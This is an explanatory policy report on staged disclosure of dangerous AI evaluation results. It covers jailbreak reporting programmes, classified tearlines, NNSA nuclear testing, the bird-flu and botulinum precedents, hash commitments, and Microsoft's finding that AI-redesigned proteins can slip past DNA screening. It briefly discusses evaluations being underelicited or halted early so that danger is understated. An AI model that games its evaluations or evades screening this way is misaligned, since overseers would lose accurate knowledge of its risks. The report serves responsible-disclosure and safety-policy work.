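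Both authors have a stake in how flaws are reported, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. But their criticism is specific, and one of their examples shows that a better channel is possible. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model lets anyone report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed a date with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber abilities. Anthropic had no equivalent programme for biological or chemical weapons.

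Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to keep reporting channels open all year, publish their grading criteria and require secrecy only for the harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could warn governments at any time. In the longer term, an independent body would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and set an embargo. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long companies took to fix them.

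Such a body would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks that thieves would want to steal, and each company it notified could leak them. It could reduce the danger by first telling companies only which models are affected and the general type of harm, then sending the method to a named engineer at each. But an engineer cannot block a method without seeing it, so the second message would have to follow within hours or days. Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though AI companies can still choose not to respond.

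## Classified information and partial release

An engineer has to see a jailbreak to block it, but people can act on many warnings without knowing their source. Airport managers who hear of a planned attack can add guards without learning which phone an intelligence agency tapped. Governments have detailed rules for separating a warning from its source, and some of those rules could apply to AI test results.

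### How governments divide a secret

Governments grade secrets by the damage a leak would do. The table, based on definitions that Pistillo and Stix collected, shows roughly how the American, British and EU levels correspond.

| Expected damage | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | No level, but agencies can mark it "controlled" | Official | Restricted |
| Damage | Confidential | Official, with the marking "sensitive" | Confidential |
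| Serious damage | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Exceptionally grave damage | Top secret | Top secret | Top secret |

To read classified information, a person must pass a background check and get a clearance for its level. They must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. A submarine engineer with a top secret clearance, for example, cannot read top secret files on vaccines. For especially sensitive subjects, the US government can set up a special access programme, which admits fewer people and has stricter rules than the classification level normally requires.

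Other markings restrict who else may see the information. Under originator control, a recipient must get permission from the agency that produced the information before passing it on or using it in another report. A "releasable to" marking names the countries or organisations, such as NATO, that may have a document.

A tearline is a version of a secret report that keeps the substance but leaves out sources and methods so that more people can read it. The name comes from printed reports, where a reader could tear off the less secret part and pass it on.

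The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's test results are not classified merely because they are dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act to mean that information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory.

### From a secret report to a tearline

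Suppose an AI security institute tests an unreleased model and writes this (all the details are invented):

> SECRET. From 3 to 14 March we tested Model K, which its developer plans to release in May. With our agent software and 50 million tokens per attempt, it took control of a Harrow 4 water-pump controller in 7 of 10 attempts, without human help. It used an unfixed flaw in the remote-maintenance login. An informant reports that a criminal group is waiting for a model that can do this. The transcripts are attached.

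A neighbouring country uses the same pumps, but nobody at its water companies has a clearance. The institute could send them this:

> OFFICIAL. Releasable to partner governments and water companies. By May, a public AI model will probably be able to take over some widely used water-pump controllers without human help. We have high confidence in this, based on repeated tests. Operators should take remote maintenance off the public internet by 20 April and report unexplained logins to the contact below.

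The institute has removed the names of the model and the controller, the testing method and every trace of the informant. The released version still includes a description of the danger, the institute's level of confidence, the deadline and the advice. A first-stage signal alone, such as "a model has crossed our cyber threshold", would not have told the water companies what to do.

The tearline is less useful than the full report because, without the controller's name, every operator has to act, including those whose pumps are safe. The institute could give the name to the neighbour's cyber agency at the secret level, and the agency could then contact the affected operators. The advice about remote maintenance also gives attackers a hint, which the institute cannot remove without making the warning useless.

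### Nuclear tests of Anthropic's models

The closest existing example in AI is the testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The formal partnership began in February 2024, and the NNSA started testing Claude 3 Sonnet that April. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

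A private company would struggle to do these tests alone, because whoever grades a model's answers about weapons has to know the correct answers, which may be secret. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in early 2025, when it tested its deep research tool on nuclear questions without access to classified information.

In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear tests of its own. Anthropic did not publish the NNSA's findings and received only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency. The table shows how the information was divided.

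| Group | What it gets |
|---|---|
| NNSA testers | The tests and their full results |
| Anthropic | High-level metrics, guidance and a list of warning signs |
| Other AI developers | Anthropic's method for using the list, which it promised to share through the Frontier Model Forum |
| The public | The fact that the tests take place, and figures on the filter that Anthropic built from the list |

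In the nuclear tests, the government knows more about the dangerous abilities of Anthropic's model than Anthropic does. In biology, the details mostly go from Anthropic to its outside testers, who receive its complete assessment, including some thresholds and results that it withholds from the public.

The list of warning signs is the part that most resembles a tearline. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote the list to separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that Anthropic could receive. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen. Because the NNSA would not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, they checked the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. The NNSA confirmed which prompts the classifier should flag, and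 Anthropic adjusted it and tried again.

Anthropic announced the result in August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts concerned weapons. In real use almost every conversation is harmless, so false alarms matter much more than they did in the test. There, the classifier mistook discussions of Middle East news for attempts at misuse until Anthropic added a step that reviewed flagged conversations together. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

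The NNSA therefore gave a company something it could use without revealing the secrets behind it. But the public has never had even a first-stage signal, because neither party has announced whether any model crossed a nuclear danger threshold. Anthropic's later reports may offer even less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks.

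The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. The spokesperson did not say whether the nuclear tests would continue.

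### Classified testing by other agencies

Much less is public about other classified tests. A US national security memorandum of October 2024 assigned unclassified pre-release tests to the institute now called CAISI and classified tests to other agencies. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it kept this split and asked the institute to lead unclassified evaluations.

In 2026 the US government gave classified assessment a larger role. A White House executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments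 with developers "as appropriate". Developers can choose whether to give the government early access, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

Both the threshold and the test results may therefore be secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which has public criteria for its riskiest class of models. An allied government told that a model was "covered" would know that the NSA took its cyber abilities seriously, but not what the model could do. There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since a hostile state could learn from it which attacks the NSA worries about, and the test questions could end up in training data. It is harder to justify hiding a general description of the threshold.

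The UK's AISI is more open about cyber tests. For example, it published Mythos Preview's score on expert-level hacking exercises. Pistillo and Stix thought in 2024 that the institute most likely marked information it received in confidence from developers as "official-sensitive-commercial", which is below secret. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that analysis by the UK and US institutes informed its views on chemical weapons, but it did not publish their findings.

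### Sharing between institutes

Pistillo and Stix propose guarding information more tightly as a model nears a red line. An institute could treat information about a simple early capability as ordinary confidential business information, mark later findings as controlled, and classify the most serious ones. At that point, it would deal only with company staff who had security clearances. The institute would alert its counterparts abroad whenever a model reached a new zone, provided they could keep the information safe.

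Much of the legal groundwork for sharing classified results exists. The EU has agreements with the UK and the US under which each side protects the other's classified information at the equivalent level, shows it only to cleared people and passes nothing on without written consent. Pistillo and Stix suggest a "releasable to AISI" marking for staff at partner institutes, and tearlines for cases where even that would reveal too much. In 2024 the UK institute shared its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart.

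Fewer people hear about a danger as it grows, because the results become more highly classified. A health ministry whose staff lack clearances might learn about a harmless early capability but not about the dangerous one that follows. The plan therefore works only if someone writes a tearline, a version cleared for wider release, every time an institute raises the classification.

Thurnherr is more cautious about sharing with a whole network of institutes. She sorts information into three classes, based on whether it might belong to a company and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a more capable model.

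| Class | Examples | What the UK and US should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

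The most important warnings in two-stage disclosure concern unreleased models, and Thurnherr would keep such information from the network. But Pistillo and Stix would have the institutes alert each other while a model is still unreleased. A short alert might satisfy both positions, since Thurnherr worries mainly that valuable details will leak. She accepts that institutes might share less detailed reports of cyber incidents, and the same reasoning could apply to test results.

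Thurnherr also worries that companies will stop cooperating if an institute shares too much. This is especially a problem for the EU's AI Office, which both studies models and enforces the AI Act, so a company might fear that a warning would be used against it. In *Looking Ahead* (2025), Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues recommend that the AI Office and the UK institute share methods and tools but work separately on tests that need sensitive information. Pistillo and Stix suggest a barrier inside the AI Office between the staff who receive warnings and those who enforce the law.

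The network has since moved towards the safer items on Thurnherr's list. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's work as exchanging knowledge about how to test AI, and does not mention alerts about particular models.

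The UK may also have fewer early warnings to pass on. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### Overclassification

Officials tend to classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that as much as half of all classified information might not need to be secret. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, put the share at three-quarters of the classified material he had read. Both figures are impressions rather than measurements, but the volume of secrets is huge, with US agencies reporting about 95 million classification decisions in 2012 alone.

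Under American rules, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, and must not use secrecy to hide mistakes. But they rarely face consequences for classifying too much and can lose their careers for releasing too much. Staff at an AI security institute would face the same incentives.

The White House's new testing framework may be an example. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials announced the framework's completion on 3 August but withheld the document, its test measures and its start date. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models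 remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Some of the test measures may be sensitive, but a description of who submits a model, when, and to whom would be of little use to an attacker.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a government can always release a document later but can never take one back. This is a good reason to classify in doubtful cases, provided someone reviews the decision later. AI results also lose their sensitivity quickly, because a public model may soon have the same ability. An institute could therefore classify a result for 12 months and require a new decision to keep it secret longer.

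### Warnings that stop short

Excessive secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who could use it. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had flown to Los Angeles, and that his associate Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa. The CIA did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. Late that month an FBI agent in New York who was investigating al-Qaeda offered to help find Mihdhar. A colleague refused because she believed that rules on intelligence material barred criminal investigators from the search. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have joined the search for Mihdhar, who was with Hazmi on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

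Nobody can be sure that better sharing would have stopped the attacks. But the remedy the commission proposed in 2004 is very close to two-stage disclosure. The commission wanted agencies to separate information from sources and methods as soon as they wrote a report, and to start with the most widely shareable version that was still meaningful, rather than waiting for someone to request a tearline. Anyone who needed more could ask for it, and the system would record every request.

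Engineers at AI companies who could fix a danger may lack the clearance to read about it. US clearances are normally open only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. In 2024 and 2025 a top secret clearance took around eight months on average, longer than the roughly seven months Anthropic took to go from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. Power and telephone companies have faced similar obstacles, and in 2017 a panel of executives that advised the US president asked for faster clearances and better access to secure rooms.

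Companies could get clearances for a few people in advance, as Pistillo and Stix suggest. OpenAI already had some cleared researchers in early 2025, when it announced work with the US national laboratories. But a cleared employee who learns of a danger is little use if they cannot explain it to colleagues. The NNSA's list of warning signs solved this problem better, because Anthropic's ordinary safety staff could work with it.

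### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In 1953 the US Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The government argued that releasing the report would endanger secret equipment on board, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and gave no technical details of the equipment.

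A partial release can mislead people even if every fact in it comes from the secret original. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a shorter public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the caveats, which made judgments read like facts. Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. The classified estimate was wrong too, but its readers could see where analysts had doubts. A tearline about an AI test should therefore express the same level of confidence as the original.

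The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions. Secret testing requires much the same faith from the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier agreements that allowed CAISI's parent agency to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

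Defenders can answer that legislators on intelligence committees, inspectors and cleared scientists can read classified reports and check secret claims. Those reviewers could publish a sentence on whether the evidence supports the claim, as METR did after reading Anthropic's unredacted risk report. This works only if they are independent of the agency that made the claim and free to disagree with it in public.

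Freedom-of-information laws, which let people request government documents, provide another argument for secrecy. A company might refuse to give an institute its test results if a rival or an attacker could then request them. Pistillo and Stix note that US law exempts properly classified information and that the UK has an exemption for national security, though UK officials must usually weigh the public interest in release before applying it. Both countries also protect commercial secrets under separate exemptions, so institutes do not need to classify a document just to keep it from a company's competitors.

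### Leaks by insiders

Wider sharing after 2001 also led to a large leak. The State Department opened a database of diplomatic cables to military users. In 2010 one of those users, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 250,000 of the cables to WikiLeaks. The department then cut off the military's access.

Stricter rules do not help if nobody enforces them. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top secret clearance because he maintained systems that carried intelligence. In 2022 and 2023 he posted secrets about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group. An Air Force investigation found that his superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and had not done enough about it. He received a 15-year prison sentence.

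About four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information and very few leak it on this scale, which suggests that vetting and the threat of prison work. But one person can do a lot of damage, especially with access to a large collection. The Congressional Research Service warns that the 2026 order could create such a collection by storing sensitive details about AI models together in federal systems, which attackers would target.

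Institutes could limit the damage from a leak by keeping second-stage details in separate compartments and sending most recipients only a tearline, a less sensitive version cleared for wider release. They could let specialists read the most dangerous material in a secure room without taking copies, and check the access records early enough for an investigation to prevent a leak. A partner that needed the transcripts would lose time sending someone to read them, but a water company that only needed to disconnect its pumps could act on the tearline right away.

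## Controlled access to withheld methods in biology

Governments can share secrets with selected people because they have clearances, secure rooms and penalties for leaks. Most biologists have no such system, and they normally publish their methods in full so that others can repeat the work. When a finding has seemed too dangerous for that, somebody has had to improvise a way to share it with only some readers.

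### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely passes between people. In 2011 two teams with US government funding found ways to make it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use to predict how a virus will behave in humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. The conclusion mattered to health officials because nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, but the methods might have helped someone make such a virus.

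The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the first members received copies by courier on 12 October, with orders to destroy them after the review. On 21 November the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. In December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepted the advice and said the government was working on a secure way to share the methods and data.

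The government never managed to set up controlled access to withheld methods. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, list the practical questions it faced: who would store the material and decide who could see it (including researchers who applied years later), how to stop those readers from passing it on, and how to get it across borders. According to Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, no agency was willing to take on the job.

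The restriction was supposed to get the details to flu experts around the world, but export law made sending them abroad much harder. The US exempts basic research from its controls on technology that could be used in weapons, but only if researchers share their results openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the two teams lost this exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limit access. By March 2012 foreign experts could read the revised papers at a board meeting only under special American and Dutch licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies.

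Redaction raised other legal and diplomatic problems. Freedom-of-information laws in other countries might have forced officials there to release the details. Countries shared flu samples under a 2011 agreement that promised them some of the benefits of the research. Officials in places such as Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a refusal to share. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that American policy since 1985 had allowed basic research to be either published openly or classified, with nothing in between. Classification was impractical because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

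In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of mostly flu researchers recommended full publication. When the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, officials told its members that they could not share the details with only some people. The board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published on 2 May and *Science* on 22 June.

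The board also had scientific reasons for changing its mind. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm and might improve the monitoring of wild viruses. The researchers had clarified that their viruses were less deadly to ferrets than some members had assumed. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still be misused directly, and that existing monitoring was too weak to benefit much from it. But Berns thought the practical failure was decisive: "The truth is that they found out they couldn't make redaction work".

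Both sides of the vote asked the government to build a system for controlled access because they expected more cases. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had "kicked the can down the road" by ruling out redaction. He had already heard at the meeting about another result of Fouchier's that could raise the same problem. *Nature*'s editors decided that they would not redact key details of papers or limit access to them in future.

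Gottron and Shea thought the government might have overcome the obstacles with enough money. It already vetted scientists who handled the most dangerous pathogens, and could have vetted readers in a similar way. But it had only four months between the board's two recommendations, and the papers were already with the journals. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw them, so the warning was public before anyone had worked out how to share the details.

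### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. It came from bacteria in a sick baby, and the team found that available antitoxins did not work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to publish the genetic sequence of a new toxin, but let the team withhold this one. Scientific American reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once an effective antitoxin existed.

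This two-stage plan was sensible on paper, with an early warning and a condition for releasing the details. But nobody had arranged for other scientists to see the sequence in the meantime, and Arnon controlled access to both it and the bacteria. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) describes the aftermath using internal emails.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacteria in 2011. In May 2012 officials from several agencies met Arnon and asked again, because they wanted to test the government's stockpiled treatments. The CDC received the bacteria in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, asked for even part of the sequence so that laboratories could learn to detect the toxin in patients. Rummel says Arnon refused and told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin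 for 30 years, was also turned down. He wrote to the journal that nobody could properly assess the discovery without the material.

The journal's editors had not meant to keep the sequence from reputable scientists. The apparent involvement of federal agencies had also reassured them. The California department told reporters that the agencies had asked for the sequence to be withheld, but it admitted in April 2014 that this was untrue. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) wrote on behalf of HHS that the government had neither read the manuscripts nor recommended withholding anything.

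NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the CDC found, less than a year after it got the bacteria, that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against the toxin. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Government scientists published the sequence that December.

The California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have lost some of its strength and so led to the original mistake. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported this explanation from a CDC scientist, who called it a guess. The team was still partly right. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, notes that existing antitoxins work much less efficiently against this toxin than against the standard ones.

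The CDC therefore spent at least two years waiting for the bacteria and less than one testing them. If the toxin really had been untreatable, researchers would have lost those two years of work on a treatment. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, arguing that secrecy severely limited the number of groups that could develop countermeasures and made the danger harder to assess. An AI company could repeat this mistake if it announced that its model had crossed a biology threshold but kept all the evidence secret. A false alarm could then go uncorrected for as long as the company chose.

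Arnon did have reasons for caution. He worked for a state agency, and anyone could have requested the sequence under California's public records law. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that immediate release was too dangerous, but wanted the team to wait a year or two and then publish everything. That would have made the eventual paper easier to check but delayed the warning.

Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the bird-flu dispute, thought the journal was right to publish the warning without the sequence. But he argued that other laboratories could have received the sequence in confidence. He suggested putting a neutral third party in charge of the data, or setting a deadline for releasing it, so that scientists couldn't use secrecy against their competitors.

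### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. In a confidential project begun in late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the checks often missed them. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they did not show that the redesigned proteins would still be harmful.

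The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw. According to slides from Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, Microsoft approached an industry group of more than 40 companies and followed CERT's process for disclosing vulnerabilities. The makers of four screening tools took part. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, writes that the partners worked in confidence for 10 months to test the tools and develop patches. They delayed publication until the patches were widely in use. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, described the problem and reported that the patches had greatly improved detection.

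Other scientists still needed the data and code to check the work and build on it. Microsoft gave this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for AI-biology tests, the access scheme sorts information partly by how dangerous it is. The table shows how the scheme handles the questions the US government struggled with in 2012, and some it did not get to.

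| Question | Answer in the 2025 scheme |
|---|---|
| What is restricted? | Several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and the most critical software |
| Who controls it? | IBBIS, with a plan to pass it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes |
| Who can see it? | Researchers who give their identity, employer and purpose, and satisfy a committee of biosecurity experts |
| What stops them from passing it on? | A usage agreement with non-disclosure terms |
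| When does the restriction end? | When the risk has fallen, though Microsoft gives no date |
| Who pays? | Microsoft, through an endowment |
| How does it cross borders? | Microsoft's account does not mention export controls |

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Its account does not give the number of applicants, the number the committee has refused or the time a decision takes, and these figures do not seem to be public. The scheme has shown that a journal will publish a paper on these terms, but not yet that a qualified scientist can get the data quickly, which is where the botulinum arrangement failed.

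### What an AI company could copy

The 2025 scheme was easier to carry out than the one proposed for bird flu. The makers of screening tools most needed the details, and they had fixed the main problem before the paper came out. If IBBIS takes months to approve a request, the delay may hold up research, but DNA companies can keep using the patches. In 2012 the government had to find the right readers in many countries, and no patch could protect people from a flu virus.

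Microsoft's researchers also wanted the restrictions and had almost two years to plan them, whereas the bird-flu researchers accepted theirs reluctantly. An AI company with a rival a few months behind would not have that long, so it would need to choose an organisation to hold its second-stage details, agree the access rules and provide the money before it ran the tests.

That organisation should be independent enough to give critics access, so that the company does not end up in Arnon's position. A private non-profit would also be less exposed to public records requests than a government agency. The organisation could keep a log of who opened each file. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, see a similar advantage in controlling access to the tools themselves, which provides a basis for overseeing their use. The organisation could also publish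 how many requests it received, how many it refused and how long it took to answer, none of which would help an attacker.

The company would need legal advice early. Gottron and Shea explain that in 2013 American export rules covered information about certain pathogens and toxins, and counted giving controlled information to a foreign citizen inside the US as an export. Depending on the details and the current rules, a company might need a licence to send its results to a foreign AI security institute, or even to show them to some of its own staff. It could apply in advance for licences covering likely recipients.

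The 2025 case also suggests a way to handle the most awkward material in the invented case, the separate results for each stage of the volunteers' plans. The company could send the relevant parts to the few organisations that make DNA-screening tools, which could then update the tools for everyone else. A leak would be less likely than if the company told every DNA manufacturer. The toolmakers would all need the warning at about the same time because, as Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi note in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, the weaknesses researchers most often study tend to affect several tools at once, unlike typical software flaws. A consortium founded in 2024 now coordinates the response to these weaknesses.

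The company would find it much harder to say when the secrecy should end. The botulinum sequence became safer to publish once the CDC knew it had a working antitoxin, and Microsoft's data should become less dangerous as screening improves. A workable plan for producing a pathogen might stay dangerous for decades. A fixed release date like the one Keim suggested would be reckless for the plans themselves, but the company could set a date on which outside experts must decide whether to keep them secret.

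## Proving a result without revealing it

While a company keeps its evidence secret, the people it warns must decide whether to believe it. A health ministry that reads "our model has crossed the biology threshold" has only the company's word for it, and the company has a stake in whether the ministry believes the claim.

A company may understate a danger because, if its model crosses a capability threshold, it may have to add safeguards, postpone a launch that investors expect, or answer questions from regulators. It can avoid all this without lying if it makes only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's abilities or stops testing as soon as it has a reassuring result.

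A company can also benefit from overstating a danger. A model that could help build a weapon is obviously powerful, so a warning about it also advertises it to customers and investors. The warning might help the company win government contracts or argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

A company's warning about its model is more believable if the company gives up sales than if it starts selling the model the same day. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. But this is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company may have other reasons to limit a release, and scarcity is good publicity.

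Cryptographers and auditors have developed stronger checks, which let a recipient verify part of a claim without seeing the evidence behind it.

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash.

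A company can therefore commit to a document without showing it. Suppose the company in the invented case writes on 1 March that 15 of 40 volunteers with the model produced workable plans, against 4 of 40 without it, and publishes only the hash of that sentence. When it publishes the sentence itself in September, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the hash from March, which shows that the company has not changed the figures since then.

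The company should add a long random number to the sentence before hashing it, and reveal the number in September as well. Otherwise a rival who guessed the wording could work out the result in March. Each group can have from 0 to 40 workable plans, so there are 1,681 possible results, and a laptop could hash them all in less than a second.

Anthropic used commitments of this kind in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe very few of the software flaws the model had found, because more than 99 percent were still unfixed. For more than a dozen reports and working attacks, they published a hash instead. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In a footnote, they conceded that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be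 empty".

Until Anthropic releases the file, a reader knows only that Anthropic has committed to something. After the release, the reader can check the contents and confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the hash. The commitment gives a health ministry only one extra reason to act in March, which is that a company planning to lie would take a bigger risk if it had to publish the file in September.

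A dishonest company could also commit to two documents, one reporting that the model crossed the threshold and one reporting that it did not, and later reveal whichever was more convenient. A complete public list of commitments defends against this. Anthropic now keeps such a list for its software flaws and reported that it had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks any entry it abandons as withdrawn or duplicate. Outsiders can therefore count the entries that Anthropic has not revealed.

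The list also releases information in stages. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainers, the entry shows only a hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds any severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw. The hashed document contains the severity ratings from when Anthropic made the hash, so readers can later check whether a rating has changed.

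The list's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash, so an outsider can be sure only of the day the hash first appeared in public. To prove an earlier date, a company would have to give the hash to an independent party at the time.

Commitments work less well for biology, because the company could never safely publish workable plans for a pathogen. It could instead hash each part of the result separately, so that it could later publish the scores and show the plans only to an AI security institute. It could also hash its decision rule before the trial began, so that the institute could check that the company had not moved the threshold after seeing the result.

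### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the evidence. Unlike a hash commitment, it can convince a reader immediately. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but a reader cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

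A more useful program might take a secret design, test it and publish only that it passed. Google did this in 2026 to warn cryptocurrency owners about a future danger.

A bitcoin owner authorises payments with a secret key, which has a matching public key. Elliptic-curve cryptography makes it impractical for an ordinary computer to work out the secret key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built such a machine yet. The size it would need depends on the circuit, the exact sequence of operations it performs. Researchers compare circuits by the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation that largely determines the running time.

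On 31 March 2026, Babbush and Neven announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had two much more efficient circuits. One needed fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that a machine with under 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could run either circuit in a few minutes.

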